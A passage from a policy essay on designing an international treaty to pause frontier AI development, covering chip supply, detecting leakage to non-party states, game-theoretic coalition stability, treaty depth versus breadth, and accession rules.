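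China is the only country close to having a separate supply of AI chips, and it is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and part of it depends on stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts. With only Chinese-made memory, it could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

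These percentages can make China look weaker than it is. By Cottier's ratio, the largest American data centre will hold more than a million H100-equivalents, so one year of Huawei's production could fill about three-quarters of it. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper specifications, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

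Chip controls could therefore slow China but probably could not stop it from reaching the level at which the United States had frozen development. If China were a founder, the same controls would be much stronger, because none of the remaining outsiders has a company like Huawei. But the founders would have to count chips at Chinese factories as well as those leaving Taiwan.

### Whether middle powers could become frontier developers

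If the United States and China both joined, the most advanced developer outside the agreement would probably be a group of middle powers. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that countries with substantial AI skills but too little scale pool their compute, researchers and data. They argue that such a partnership could build frontier models within the next few years, and that without it these countries would have to depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind.

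The compute they have in mind is mostly European. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and five planned EU "gigafactories" are each due to have more than 100,000 by 2027. That would be enough for a serious project, although they concede that keeping up as the frontier advances would take significantly more investment. They project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, but caution that such figures are unreliable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading supercomputer in 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power.

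An agreement between the United States and China to halt frontier development would change this calculation. If they stopped at the level of a 2026 training run, which the blueprint estimates would cost about $1.1 billion, and the compute needed to match it then fell threefold a year, the partnership could match it in 2028 for about $120 million. It could wait for the cost to fall instead of chasing a frontier that gets more expensive every year. Such an agreement would be the best opportunity middle powers have had to catch up.

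The blueprint is also optimistic about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the 87 include emigrants who may have spent their careers in California, and citations are a poor guide to who can run a very large training project. The blueprint says good salaries and a responsible mission would bring many emigrants home. A ban on frontier work in the United States might have a larger effect, since leaving would no longer mean giving up a frontier job.

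Hardware is the plan's weak point. The blueprint acknowledges in its notes that access to enough compute "means U.S.-produced GPUs". Today a partnership could probably become a close follower if its members paid for it and the United States kept selling chips. If the agreement's founders stopped selling them, the partnership would have to rely on the chips it already had. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could use their own leverage over chipmaking to retaliate, which is another reason to bring them into the agreement early. The blueprint seeks influence over global rules, and a share in the agreement might give some governments enough influence that they would not need the project.

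### Early signs of leakage

New construction should be the first visible sign that AI development is moving outside the agreement. Epoch estimates Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment, and members could use the same method to monitor non-party states. A site whose computers draw 170 megawatts, as Horinger's do, is hard to hide during construction. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside will train a frontier model or serve ordinary customers, so a new site would be a reason to ask questions but not proof of a violation.

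Trade records can show chips moving between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch published that comparison in September 2026, too late to stop the shipments. Members that exchanged customs data every month could spot such a mismatch much sooner. Regulators might also be able to check where individual chips are, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses the feasibility and cost of doing so.

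Movements of people are harder to detect. Several senior researchers taking jobs in the same non-party state, or a laboratory there suddenly stopping publication, would justify a closer look. MIRI also proposes interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

Model releases are the last sign that outsiders are catching up, because a developer in a non-party state that publishes a model at the members' frozen level has already caught up. Members should instead track how much compute outsiders need to reach lower levels, because a faster fall in that amount would shorten every estimate in the table. Leakage is the growth that the agreement itself causes, so members need to start collecting all these figures at least a year before the limits take effect to have a baseline.

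## Checking whether members have reason to stay

A government that finds itself worse off as a member of an agreement can give notice and leave, and no world court or police force can make it stay. The economist Scott Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer staying to leaving, given what the others would actually do if it left.

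Barrett treats keeping members in a treaty as a harder problem than getting them to comply. A member that openly breaks the treaty can gain at most what it would gain by leaving, so a credible threat strong enough to keep it from leaving will also keep it from cheating. But this holds only if the other members notice the cheating. A state that secretly trained a frontier system would get the benefits of leaving while the others kept complying.

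### The conditions for a stable coalition

Economists check whether a group will hold with two conditions. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues devised them in 1983 for cartels, in which every firm wants the others to restrict output. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied them to treaties. Let *M*(*k*) be what each member gets when the agreement has *k* members, and *O*(*k*) what each outsider gets. The agreement is stable if

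*M*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1) (internal stability), and

*O*(*k*) ≥ *M*(*k* + 1) (external stability).

The first condition holds when no member of a group of *k* states would do better as an outsider to the remaining *k* − 1. The second holds when no outsider would gain by joining.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) sets out the three stages that theorists usually assume when working out the payoffs. First, states decide separately whether to join. The members then choose the actions that give them the highest combined payoff. Finally, each outsider does what is best for itself. If a state leaves, the remaining members can therefore change their actions, and this is the only punishment in the basic model.

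### A game with 20 states

Suppose 20 identical states can each restrain their AI development. Restraint lowers a state's own payoff by 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. Without an agreement, no state restrains, because doing so would leave it 2.5 worse off, and everyone's payoff is zero. If all 20 restrained, each would get 20 − 3.5 = 16.5.

The stable agreement has only four members. Each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, while the 16 outsiders get 4 each. A fifth state would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, so it stays out and keeps its 4. If a member left, the remaining three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the agreement would break up. The leaver would fall from 0.5 to zero, so it stays. An agreement of all 20 fails the first condition, since a state that left would save 3.5, lose only 1 and end up with 19.

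If the cost of restraint rises to 19.5, restraint benefits states only when all 20 take part. Each state therefore knows that leaving would end the agreement, so all 20 join and each gains 0.5. The table also includes two costs in between.

| Cost of restraint | Members | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Gain per state if all restrained | Share of possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
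| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 16.5 | 20% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 50% |
| 15.5 | 16 | 0.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 80% |
| 19.5 | 20 | 0.5 | no outsiders | 0.5 | 100% |

The four-member agreement produces a total gain of 66 out of a possible 330, while the universal one produces all of a possible 10. In this game, membership always stops at the smallest number of members that makes restraint worthwhile, so participation is wide only when there is little to gain from it.

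Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved a general version of this result. Depending on the problem, full cooperation may be impossible among three countries or possible among 200, but an agreement that large holds only when the gains are small. More elaborate models can lead to a similar conclusion. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) finds that large coalitions become stable when cutting pollution gets much cheaper, but that countries could then achieve the same benefits on their own.

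The prediction that higher costs bring in more members found very limited support in a laboratory test. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004), a working paper from the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, reports that test and similarly limited support for a second prediction, that the number of cooperators does not depend on the size of the group. Drafters can still use the logic of the 20-state game as a warning against judging an agreement by how many members it has.

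### What changes when the assumptions are dropped

The 20 states in this example are identical, but states differ greatly in frontier AI. Suppose instead that two of them are large, and that restraint by a large state costs it 10 and gives every state 8. Neither would restrain alone. If both restrain, each gets 16 − 10 = 6, and if either left, the other would stop, so both stay. The other 18 get 16 each without restraining and have no reason to start. A coalition of just the two large states achieves about half of the possible total gain, whereas a coalition of four achieved a fifth of it when all states were alike.

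The conditions also assume that a state looks only one step ahead. When the cost is 3.5, a member that leaves the universal agreement expects the other 19 to carry on. But an agreement of 19 is not stable either. If three more states left, 16 members would remain and the first state to leave would get 16, less than the 16.5 it had before. By the same reasoning, agreements of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 members are all stable if states consider the whole chain of departures. However, a government would lose only half a unit by leaving, and to stay it must be convinced that three others would follow it out.

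Other theorists assume that any departure destroys the whole agreement. A state that left would then fall from 16.5 to zero, so universal membership would be easy to sustain. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, calls the two positions the "small stable coalitions" and "grand stable coalition" theses. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) traces the disagreement entirely to these assumptions about what happens after an exit. In the 20-state game, it is hard to believe that the agreement would collapse, because the 19 remaining states would each have to give up 15.5 to punish one state for taking an extra 2.5.

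Payments between states can widen an agreement, at least in theory. An outsider that joins spends 3.5 and gets back 1, so it loses 2.5. Four committed founders could pay each of the other 16 states slightly more than 2.5 to join. Every state would then restrain itself, and each founder would end up with about 6.5 instead of 0.5. But the recruits would get about 19, so every founder would rather be a recruit, and the plan works only if the founders cannot leave. The problem is then getting rich states to pay rather than getting states to restrain themselves, so Barrett thinks that payments alone do almost nothing for participation.

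Proposals for AI treaties often include such payments in the form of shared technology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of these proposals, notes that sharing AI resources could attract states not at the forefront of AI development. But the 20-state game suggests first asking why the states that would supply the technology would keep doing so.

The simplest remedy appears to be a minimum-participation rule, under which a treaty binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. If the 20 states set the minimum at 20, each must choose between a payoff of 16.5 and nothing, so all of them join. But if one state refused, the other 19 could still get 15.5 each by going ahead, and they would be tempted to waive the rule. The rule also stops working once the treaty is in force, unless the text makes the obligations lapse when membership falls below the minimum. Trade penalties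 on outsiders, which the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used, are another way to change these payoffs.

### Whether people form the groups that theory predicts

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested whether people would turn down a partial agreement. Students at the University of Amsterdam played in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 20 points a round and could keep them or put them into a common pot. In one version, every point in the pot paid 0.4 points to each of the four players, so contributing made money for the group but lost money for the contributor.

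Before contributing, players could volunteer for an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The organisation cost 2 points to run and formed only if every volunteer then voted for it. Standard theory predicts three members. Each would earn about 23 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, and the fourth player would earn 44 by contributing nothing.

The students mostly refused that arrangement. They went ahead in only 23% of cases when exactly three volunteered, compared with 69% when all four did. In the last five rounds, they went ahead in 94% of the cases where all four volunteered. Of the 95 organisations they formed, 79 included all four students. Contributions averaged 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 in groups that had no chance to organise.

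In a second version, each point contributed gave everyone 0.65 points. Theory predicts two members in this case, but 90 of the 132 organisations had all four players as members. Contributions were high even without an organisation, and the gain from having one (14.1 points against 12.4) was not statistically significant.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfair outcomes, and the free rider did earn almost twice as much as a member. This makes a minimum-participation rule more credible than the 20-state game suggests, because people do reject partial deals that would leave them better off. The same behaviour is a problem for clubs, and across the two versions the students ended up with no organisation in nearly half of the rounds. A government asked to restrain its laboratories while a rival carries on may refuse even if it calculates that joining would leave it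 better off.

The experiment is weaker evidence about staying than about joining, because once an organisation formed, its members could not hold back their points for the rest of the round. Different rules can also change the results. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that few players joined a coalition when members had to take full account of the benefits to one another. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of such experiments, lists a lack of chances to learn among the main obstacles. Students in Amsterdam formed more full organisations as they worked through 20 tries, but governments negotiating over frontier AI may get only one try.

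### Known and unknown thresholds

In the 20-state game, every act of restraint adds the same benefit. With some dangers, however, everyone suffers a large loss unless total restraint reaches a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, simulated such a danger with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten.

Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each chip bought paid every player €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, each player announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither binding. In other versions, a computerised wheel set the loss, the threshold or both after the players had chosen. Ten groups played each version.

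| What players knew | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference. When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures was due to a single player breaking a pledge. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged.

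The payoffs explain the collapse. If the group has exactly 150 chips and the threshold is 150, a player who withholds one saves at most €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Each player gains €0.15 from that reduction, plus the ordinary €0.05, but the chip costs its contributor €1. The ten players together gain €2, so the group should buy the chip even though no individual will.

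A little uncertainty about the threshold does no harm. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, describe a theoretical prediction that groups succeed when uncertainty is below a certain level and fail when it is above it. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, that level is a range of possible thresholds about 16 chips wide, because the last chip is worth €1 to the player who buys it only if the range is no wider than that. An uncertain threshold also seems to be better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face one.

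In theory, a known threshold also reverses the incentive to leave. Barrett's 2013 paper describes a game in which six players with €40 each must raise €120 between them or probably lose what they have left. If all sign a treaty, each pays €20. If one drops out, the other five do best to pay €84 together and leave the remaining €36 to that player, who ends up with €4 instead of €20. Barrett concludes that every state will join such a treaty if it can coordinate states at all. For coordination to work, the danger has to be large compared with the cost of avoiding it, and the states have to be able to talk. In an earlier experiment on the same game, players could not communicate, and half of the groups failed to raise the €120.

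### Which of these games frontier AI resembles

A limit on AI training differs from these games, in which contributions add up, because a single project can defeat it. A state able to build frontier AI then cannot free ride on the others, because its own departure may destroy what it hoped to enjoy. Let *B* be what avoiding the catastrophe is worth to it, *q* the probability that its own departure would cause the catastrophe, *c* the cost of restraint and *P* the prize it expects from getting ahead. In the simplest case it stays if

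*q* × *B* ≥ *c* + *P*.

If every capable government believes that crossing a particular line would be disastrous, *q* is close to one and each will hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same. A treaty is well suited to this kind of coordination problem. If nobody knows where the line is, each small step beyond the agreed limit carries only a small *q*, as each extra chip did in Magdeburg, so governments are more tempted to exceed the limit. A large prize for the leader adds to the temptation. Disagreement about *q* also weakens the agreement, since one government that puts *q* near zero is enough to restart the race.

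The capable governments are not in the first situation now, because no government or laboratory can say at what level of capability control would be lost. Numbers such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft are chosen safety margins, not measured thresholds. The experiments suggest that research to narrow the range where the threshold might lie would increase participation more than research on how bad a catastrophe would be. But it would have to narrow the range a great deal, and both Washington and Beijing would have to believe the result.

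Few states can develop frontier AI, which is a reason for some optimism. Barrett points out that two patient players who keep meeting can sustain full cooperation by each threatening to defect if the other does, but that such threats may fail among three or more players, because they can renegotiate and let the defector off. An agreement between the United States and China would be the more favourable two-player case, at least until a third state caught up.

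### Formal models of AI agreements

Several recent papers model the choice between racing and restraint, and they disagree mainly about what the winner gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region", in which a state races even though it expects to end up worse off, because it expects coming second to be worse still. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs.

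*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) accepts that the winner may take everything, but argues that nobody knows in advance who will win and that a catastrophe would hit all sides. It concludes that states should prefer coordinated restraint beforehand, if the comparison of risks favours it for each of them. The paper does not estimate those risks, so it leaves open whether this condition is met. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

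The most detailed model is in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. It covers a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, each of which can pause or secretly advance. Each country's illustrative payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both advance, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether or not the other does, so both advance and get 1.0.

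Monitoring changes this by giving the other side a chance to discover the cheating and restart, which would cut the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. To make cheating unattractive, the chance of discovery in time has to be at least 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the payoff from keeping to the pause. Gan calls the time available the response window. For a cheating follower, this is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader. The shorter the window, the more intensive the monitoring has to be. Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. With Gan's figures, if the window is shorter than 6.9 months, no level of monitoring is both sufficient and worth paying for.

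The window shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding compute and a secret project would run faster each month. Gan's follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. That time falls below the critical 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which the agreement no longer supports itself. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, and verified safety research by both sides delays it to month 25.5. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

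Month 18.9 depends on too many assumed values to be a forecast. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of the technology, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also fixes the leader's own window at 12 months. The direction of the effect is more believable than the date, and it implies that a pause that also restricted new chips would last longer. The 32% is more worrying, because it is only enough to make cheating not worth the risk, and a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

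Whether governments have reason to comply depends heavily on their beliefs, as changing two of Gan's inputs shows. Gan assumes that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances alone and 40% if both race. If each government put the risk of a lone advance above 34%, neither would want to cheat while the other complied, because cheating would be worth less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause. The dilemma would become a coordination problem, though mistrust could still lead both to race. If instead control of the technology were worth twice as much as Gan assumes, the critical window would lengthen to 8.9 months and the agreement would lose its support in about month 11.

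*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on AI chips with built-in means of proving or limiting how they are used, applies a related test to different agreement designs. The most stable agreement is the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement that only verifies behaviour is easy to leave suddenly, but the other side can leave just as suddenly once it detects the breach, so defecting first may gain very little.

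MIRI's 12 months' notice of withdrawal gives members time to react to a state that leaves openly, but a secret project gives no notice. The deadline for detecting and answering a secret project has to fit inside the response window, which shrinks during the pause, so a fixed deadline will not work for long. In Gan's example, inspectors who needed ten months to find a secret project would be in time if it began at the start of the pause. If it began a year later, they would find it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader. A treaty could set deadlines that shorten on a schedule, or end the pause on a fixed date unless the members have agreed on better monitoring by then.

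## Choosing between strict rules for few states and looser rules for many

An agreement's depth is how much it requires of its members, and its breadth is how many members it has. Many political scientists believe that drafters must give up some depth to gain breadth, and the reverse. A state that dislikes strict rules will join only if the others loosen them, so each reluctant member weakens the agreement for everyone. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, gives the European Community as an example. Six states founded it, and if they had included the rest of Western Europe, the more hesitant governments would presumably have insisted on a looser treaty.

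### Starting strict and widening later

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, proposed that the states wanting strict rules begin alone and admit each of the others once its preferences have moved closer to theirs.

Suppose seven states must choose a single limit on AI training by majority vote, and their preferred levels of strictness are 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1, where 9 is the strictest. The median, or middle preference, wins because a majority opposes any move away from it. If all seven vote, the limit is 4, and a proposal to raise it to 5 fails by four votes to three. If only the three strictest states take part, they settle on 8.

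Now suppose the three founders admit each of the other four only once it has come to prefer 6. The median falls with each arrival, from 8 to 7.5, 7, 6.5 and finally 6. The founders end up with a looser rule than they started with, but all seven states follow a rule of 6 instead of 4.

The improvement from 4 to 6 depends entirely on the assumption that preferences rise. If all seven had joined at the start and four had later come to prefer 6, a new vote would also have produced 6. Starting small therefore helps only if the strict rule does some good in the meantime, if staying outside makes the other four more willing to change, or if a large group would find it hard to tighten a loose rule later.

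Governments' support for strict AI rules could grow after a serious accident, or once the founding members had shown that such rules did not ruin their industries. It could also fall as a country's companies get closer to building frontier AI, because its government would then have more to lose from a limit.

The theory also makes the most willing states the founders, which may not produce a useful group for AI. A state without a frontier laboratory gives up little by supporting a very strict limit, while the United States and China, whose laboratories the limit is meant to restrain, might prefer the loose end of the scale. Three willing states with no laboratories could agree on 8 without restraining any developer. The sequence makes sense for a training limit only if the first group includes the leading developers, even if their rule is looser than some outsiders would like.

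*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models how a small first coalition can grow large when its members cooperate only partially. It also contrasts narrow, deep, long-lived agreements with broad, shallow, short-lived ones, so drafters choosing between them are also choosing how long the rules will last.

### When members can take on different obligations

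Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from requiring every member to follow the same rule. If two states want a clean lake and a third does not, the first two gain nothing by polluting more to please the third. They can set low limits for themselves and a higher one for the third, as long as that limit is below what the third would otherwise emit.

In Gilligan's formal model, one state proposes a separate limit for each member, and every invited state must accept before the agreement takes effect. In a numerical example with five states, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without an agreement, and the fifth, which is more reluctant to cut, would emit 2.

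| Pollution by | No agreement | Agreement without the reluctant state | Agreement of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposing state | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of three other states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| The reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Adding the reluctant state makes the agreement deeper. Its cut benefits the other members, so the proposer can ask three of them to cut more in return.

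The reluctant state would do even better by staying out while the other four cut their pollution. Gilligan's model rules this out by requiring unanimous acceptance, so a refusal only prolongs the talks. Gilligan acknowledges that this requirement is a limitation. It leaves out the free riding that makes large coalitions unstable in Barrett's work.

Even when members share one rule, its effect depends on whether it sets an exact level or a minimum. Suppose that without an agreement, each of the seven states would practise its preferred strictness, for a total of 34. An exact level of 4 for all seven would let the three strictest states relax, and the total would fall to 28. A minimum of 4 would let those three keep their stricter rules, and the total would rise to 40. If only the three founders adopted a minimum of 8, the total would be 35. But in a race, a government may be unwilling to restrain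 its laboratories much more than its rivals restrain theirs.

Some AI safety rules can vary between members. A state with frontier laboratories could report its large training runs, while a state with none reported only incidents and chip imports. Inspectors could visit more often where there is more compute. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that tailored agreements take each state's costs into account, but that negotiating many of them is expensive. Putting a formula in a single treaty can avoid much of that expense. For example, a treaty could require one inspection a year for every 50,000 advanced chips, so that states with more chips would be inspected more often under the same text.

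A limit on the most dangerous training runs cannot vary in this way. Gilligan's result relies on harms that add up, so that one state's deeper cut can make up for another's smaller one. A training limit can be defeated by a single project. Chip controls have a similar weakness, because smugglers will buy wherever licences are easiest to get. Members also need one definition of a reportable incident, or their reports will not be comparable.

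The case for starting with few states is therefore strongest for training limits and chip controls. For reporting and inspection, Gilligan's argument supports inviting many states from the start.

### What the treaty data show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006 (from 1 to 180) and recorded whether its text contained certain features. They controlled statistically for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

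| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance available to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

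Specific targets deterred countries, as the trade-off predicts, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not, possibly because most of them were little more than nominal. Bernauer and colleagues could not rule this out because they recorded only whether a feature was present. The result is therefore weak evidence of how governments would react to foreign inspectors in their most valuable data centres.

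A larger problem is that the data include only treaties that governments agreed on. If seven of ten proposals for strict inspection collapse in negotiation, the three that survive are the ones most governments already liked. Those three attract many ratifications, and a researcher who sees only them would wrongly conclude that inspection does not deter governments from joining. In the nuclear testing talks, the proposed ban with inspectors on Soviet soil never became a treaty, so such a dataset would omit it, while the version without inspectors drew more than 100 signatories.

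Negotiators can also weaken a text in advance to attract more members, so Bernauer and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter countries, and perhaps the effect of monitoring and enforcement too. The very large figure for assistance may be too high because negotiators are most likely to offer aid in treaties that need developing countries to join.

Later research has not settled the matter. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), in *The Participation Dilemma*, reviewed studies of environmental treaties and concluded that stricter treaties deter countries from joining, but that some features, including financial assistance, can make a treaty more effective without deterring them. They call the existing results patchy. One of those studies, by Leinaweaver, examined 55 agreements and found that precise targets attracted ratifications, the opposite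 of what Bernauer and colleagues found. Leinaweaver also found more ratifications where a treaty had a minimum-participation rule, and *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) likewise argues that such rules make ratification easier.

Differences in government capacity might explain the conflict over precise targets. Kassab and Zaki (2025), in *Agree to disagree?*, argue that precision attracts countries when most of them have capable institutions, but reduces participation when capacities are very uneven or many countries have little. In their data on five climate agreements from 1995 to 2018, vague wording generally reduced ratification. Five agreements is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible for AI, where few governments have staff who could check the size of a training run. Helping other countries train their regulators might therefore bring more of them into an agreement without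 loosening its rules.

*An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* (2023) finds that regional agreements attract higher participation than global ones. A regional agreement would not do much for frontier AI because the two leading countries are on different continents. The study's advice to secure early ratification by key players is easier to apply.

These studies mostly compare treaties with one another. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) instead follows the growth of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), founded in the late 1940s, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. The paper estimates how much more two countries traded when both were members, controlling for lasting features of each pair and year-to-year changes in each country.

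When GATT had ten members, joint membership raised trade between two countries by about a fifth. The effect shrank as more countries joined, and it was no longer statistically significant by around 1964, when GATT had about 60 members. The WTO's effect was nearly 50% in 1995, when it had 98 members, but was no longer statistically significant in 2005, when it had about 148. A second method, which also counted pairs of countries with little or no trade, showed the decline for the WTO but not for GATT.

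Bearce and colleagues attribute the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership to the custom of deciding by consensus. Each new member could block new rules, and under GATT the losing country in a dispute could block the ruling against it. If they are right, treaty drafters could reduce the trade-off by limiting vetoes.

A looser trade agreement with many members can increase total trade more than a stricter one with few, even if it has a smaller effect on each pair of members, because ten members form 45 pairs and 60 members form 1,770. Having more pairs helps much less with a limit on AI training, which a single exempt laboratory could defeat.

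Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off between breadth and depth affects a group's initial trade agreement, when a large membership brings more varied preferences. They expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. This fits the advice to start small, but it assumes that the first group will want a second stage.

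### How staged widening fails

The founders may write terms that suit themselves and then make them hard to change. In the seven-state example, they could require unanimous consent to alter their rule of 8, so a state that now preferred 6 would have to accept 8 or stay out. The unanimity requirement would protect a good safety rule, but also an exemption for the founders' own laboratories. The founders of the 1963 test ban kept a veto over amendments, and the United States was still prepared to use it in 1991.

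Founders may also choose new members for the wrong reasons. *Joining the Club* (Davis and Wilf, 2017) reports that political ties mattered more than trade policy in determining which states joined GATT and the WTO. Members used their discretion to recruit some countries for foreign policy reasons, and some applicants were not yet free traders. An AI agreement run this way could admit a friendly state with weak controls and exclude a rival with strong ones.

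States that have to wait may build a rival body. The four left out of the example could form their own group and settle on a rule of about 2.5. The state that prefers 4 could then belong to a group without first moving to 6. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2024) treats building a counter-institution as a particularly challenging way to contest an existing order. The article is about the United States, which helped to found the trade order it now contests, so founders as well as latecomers can do this. WAICO, an existing AI body with 38 founding members, could adopt weaker safety rules of its own.

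The technology may also spread before the second stage. If the preferences of the four outsiders rise by one point a year, the state that starts at 4 is ready to join after two years, the state at 3 after three, and the state at 1 after five. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, an outsider with a tenth of the members' compute reaches their frozen level in about 2.1 years. If that outsider were the state that started at 3, it would catch up about 11 months before it was ready to join. Joining might then mean giving up a system it already had, which could lower its preference again.

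### What to settle before the first stage

A drafter should first separate the rules that must be identical across states from those that can vary. The agreement could then open its reporting duties to every state at once and begin the training limit with a smaller group that includes the leading developers.

The treaty should fix the dates of its reviews, because satisfied founders could postpone an unscheduled review indefinitely. Five years between reviews would be too long if a well-equipped outside state could catch up in about two years. A yearly review would leave some time to negotiate with that state and for its legislature to ratify.

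Some events should also trigger an offer of membership between reviews. One could be a non-party's largest data centre passing a set number of advanced chips, which members could estimate from satellite images and trade records. The number would have to fall over time. If 100,000 chips were the right trigger in the first year and the compute needed fell threefold a year, the equivalent two years later would be about 11,000. Another trigger should be a developer outside the agreement releasing a model at the members' frozen level. The treaty should say what members must do after a trigger, for example open talks within 90 days on terms they have already published.

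Admission standards should be based on a government's conduct, since nobody can observe its preferences. Whatever voting rule governs admission, an applicant could show that its law already contains the training limit and that its data centres have passed a trial inspection. The treaty should also promise any technical help that applicants need to meet these standards, and specify who will pay for it.

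The founders also need to decide whether new members can renegotiate the training limit. In the example, each admission loosened it, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls has weaker rules than the narrower Western group it replaced. A treaty could let newcomers help revise the rules on reporting and inspection while making the training limit harder to loosen than to tighten.

Finally, the treaty should include a plan in case the second stage never happens. It could require members to tighten controls on chip sales or renegotiate the limit if a state with a large amount of compute has not joined by a fixed date. Without such a provision, members could remain bound by a limit that an outsider had already exceeded.

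## Writing the accession clause

Under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can accede to a treaty in three cases. The treaty may allow it, the negotiating states may have agreed to it in some other way, or all the parties may agree to it later. If the text is silent and nobody can show that the negotiating states agreed to accession, every existing party can veto any newcomer.

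MIRI's first draft treaty has fifteen articles, including one on withdrawal but none on accession. It would deny AI chips to non-parties and allow parties to sabotage or attack a state that tries to build superintelligence. A state willing to comply could therefore face those measures with no assured way to join. MIRI offers the text only as an illustration, and a real treaty would surely have an accession clause.

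### Open to every state

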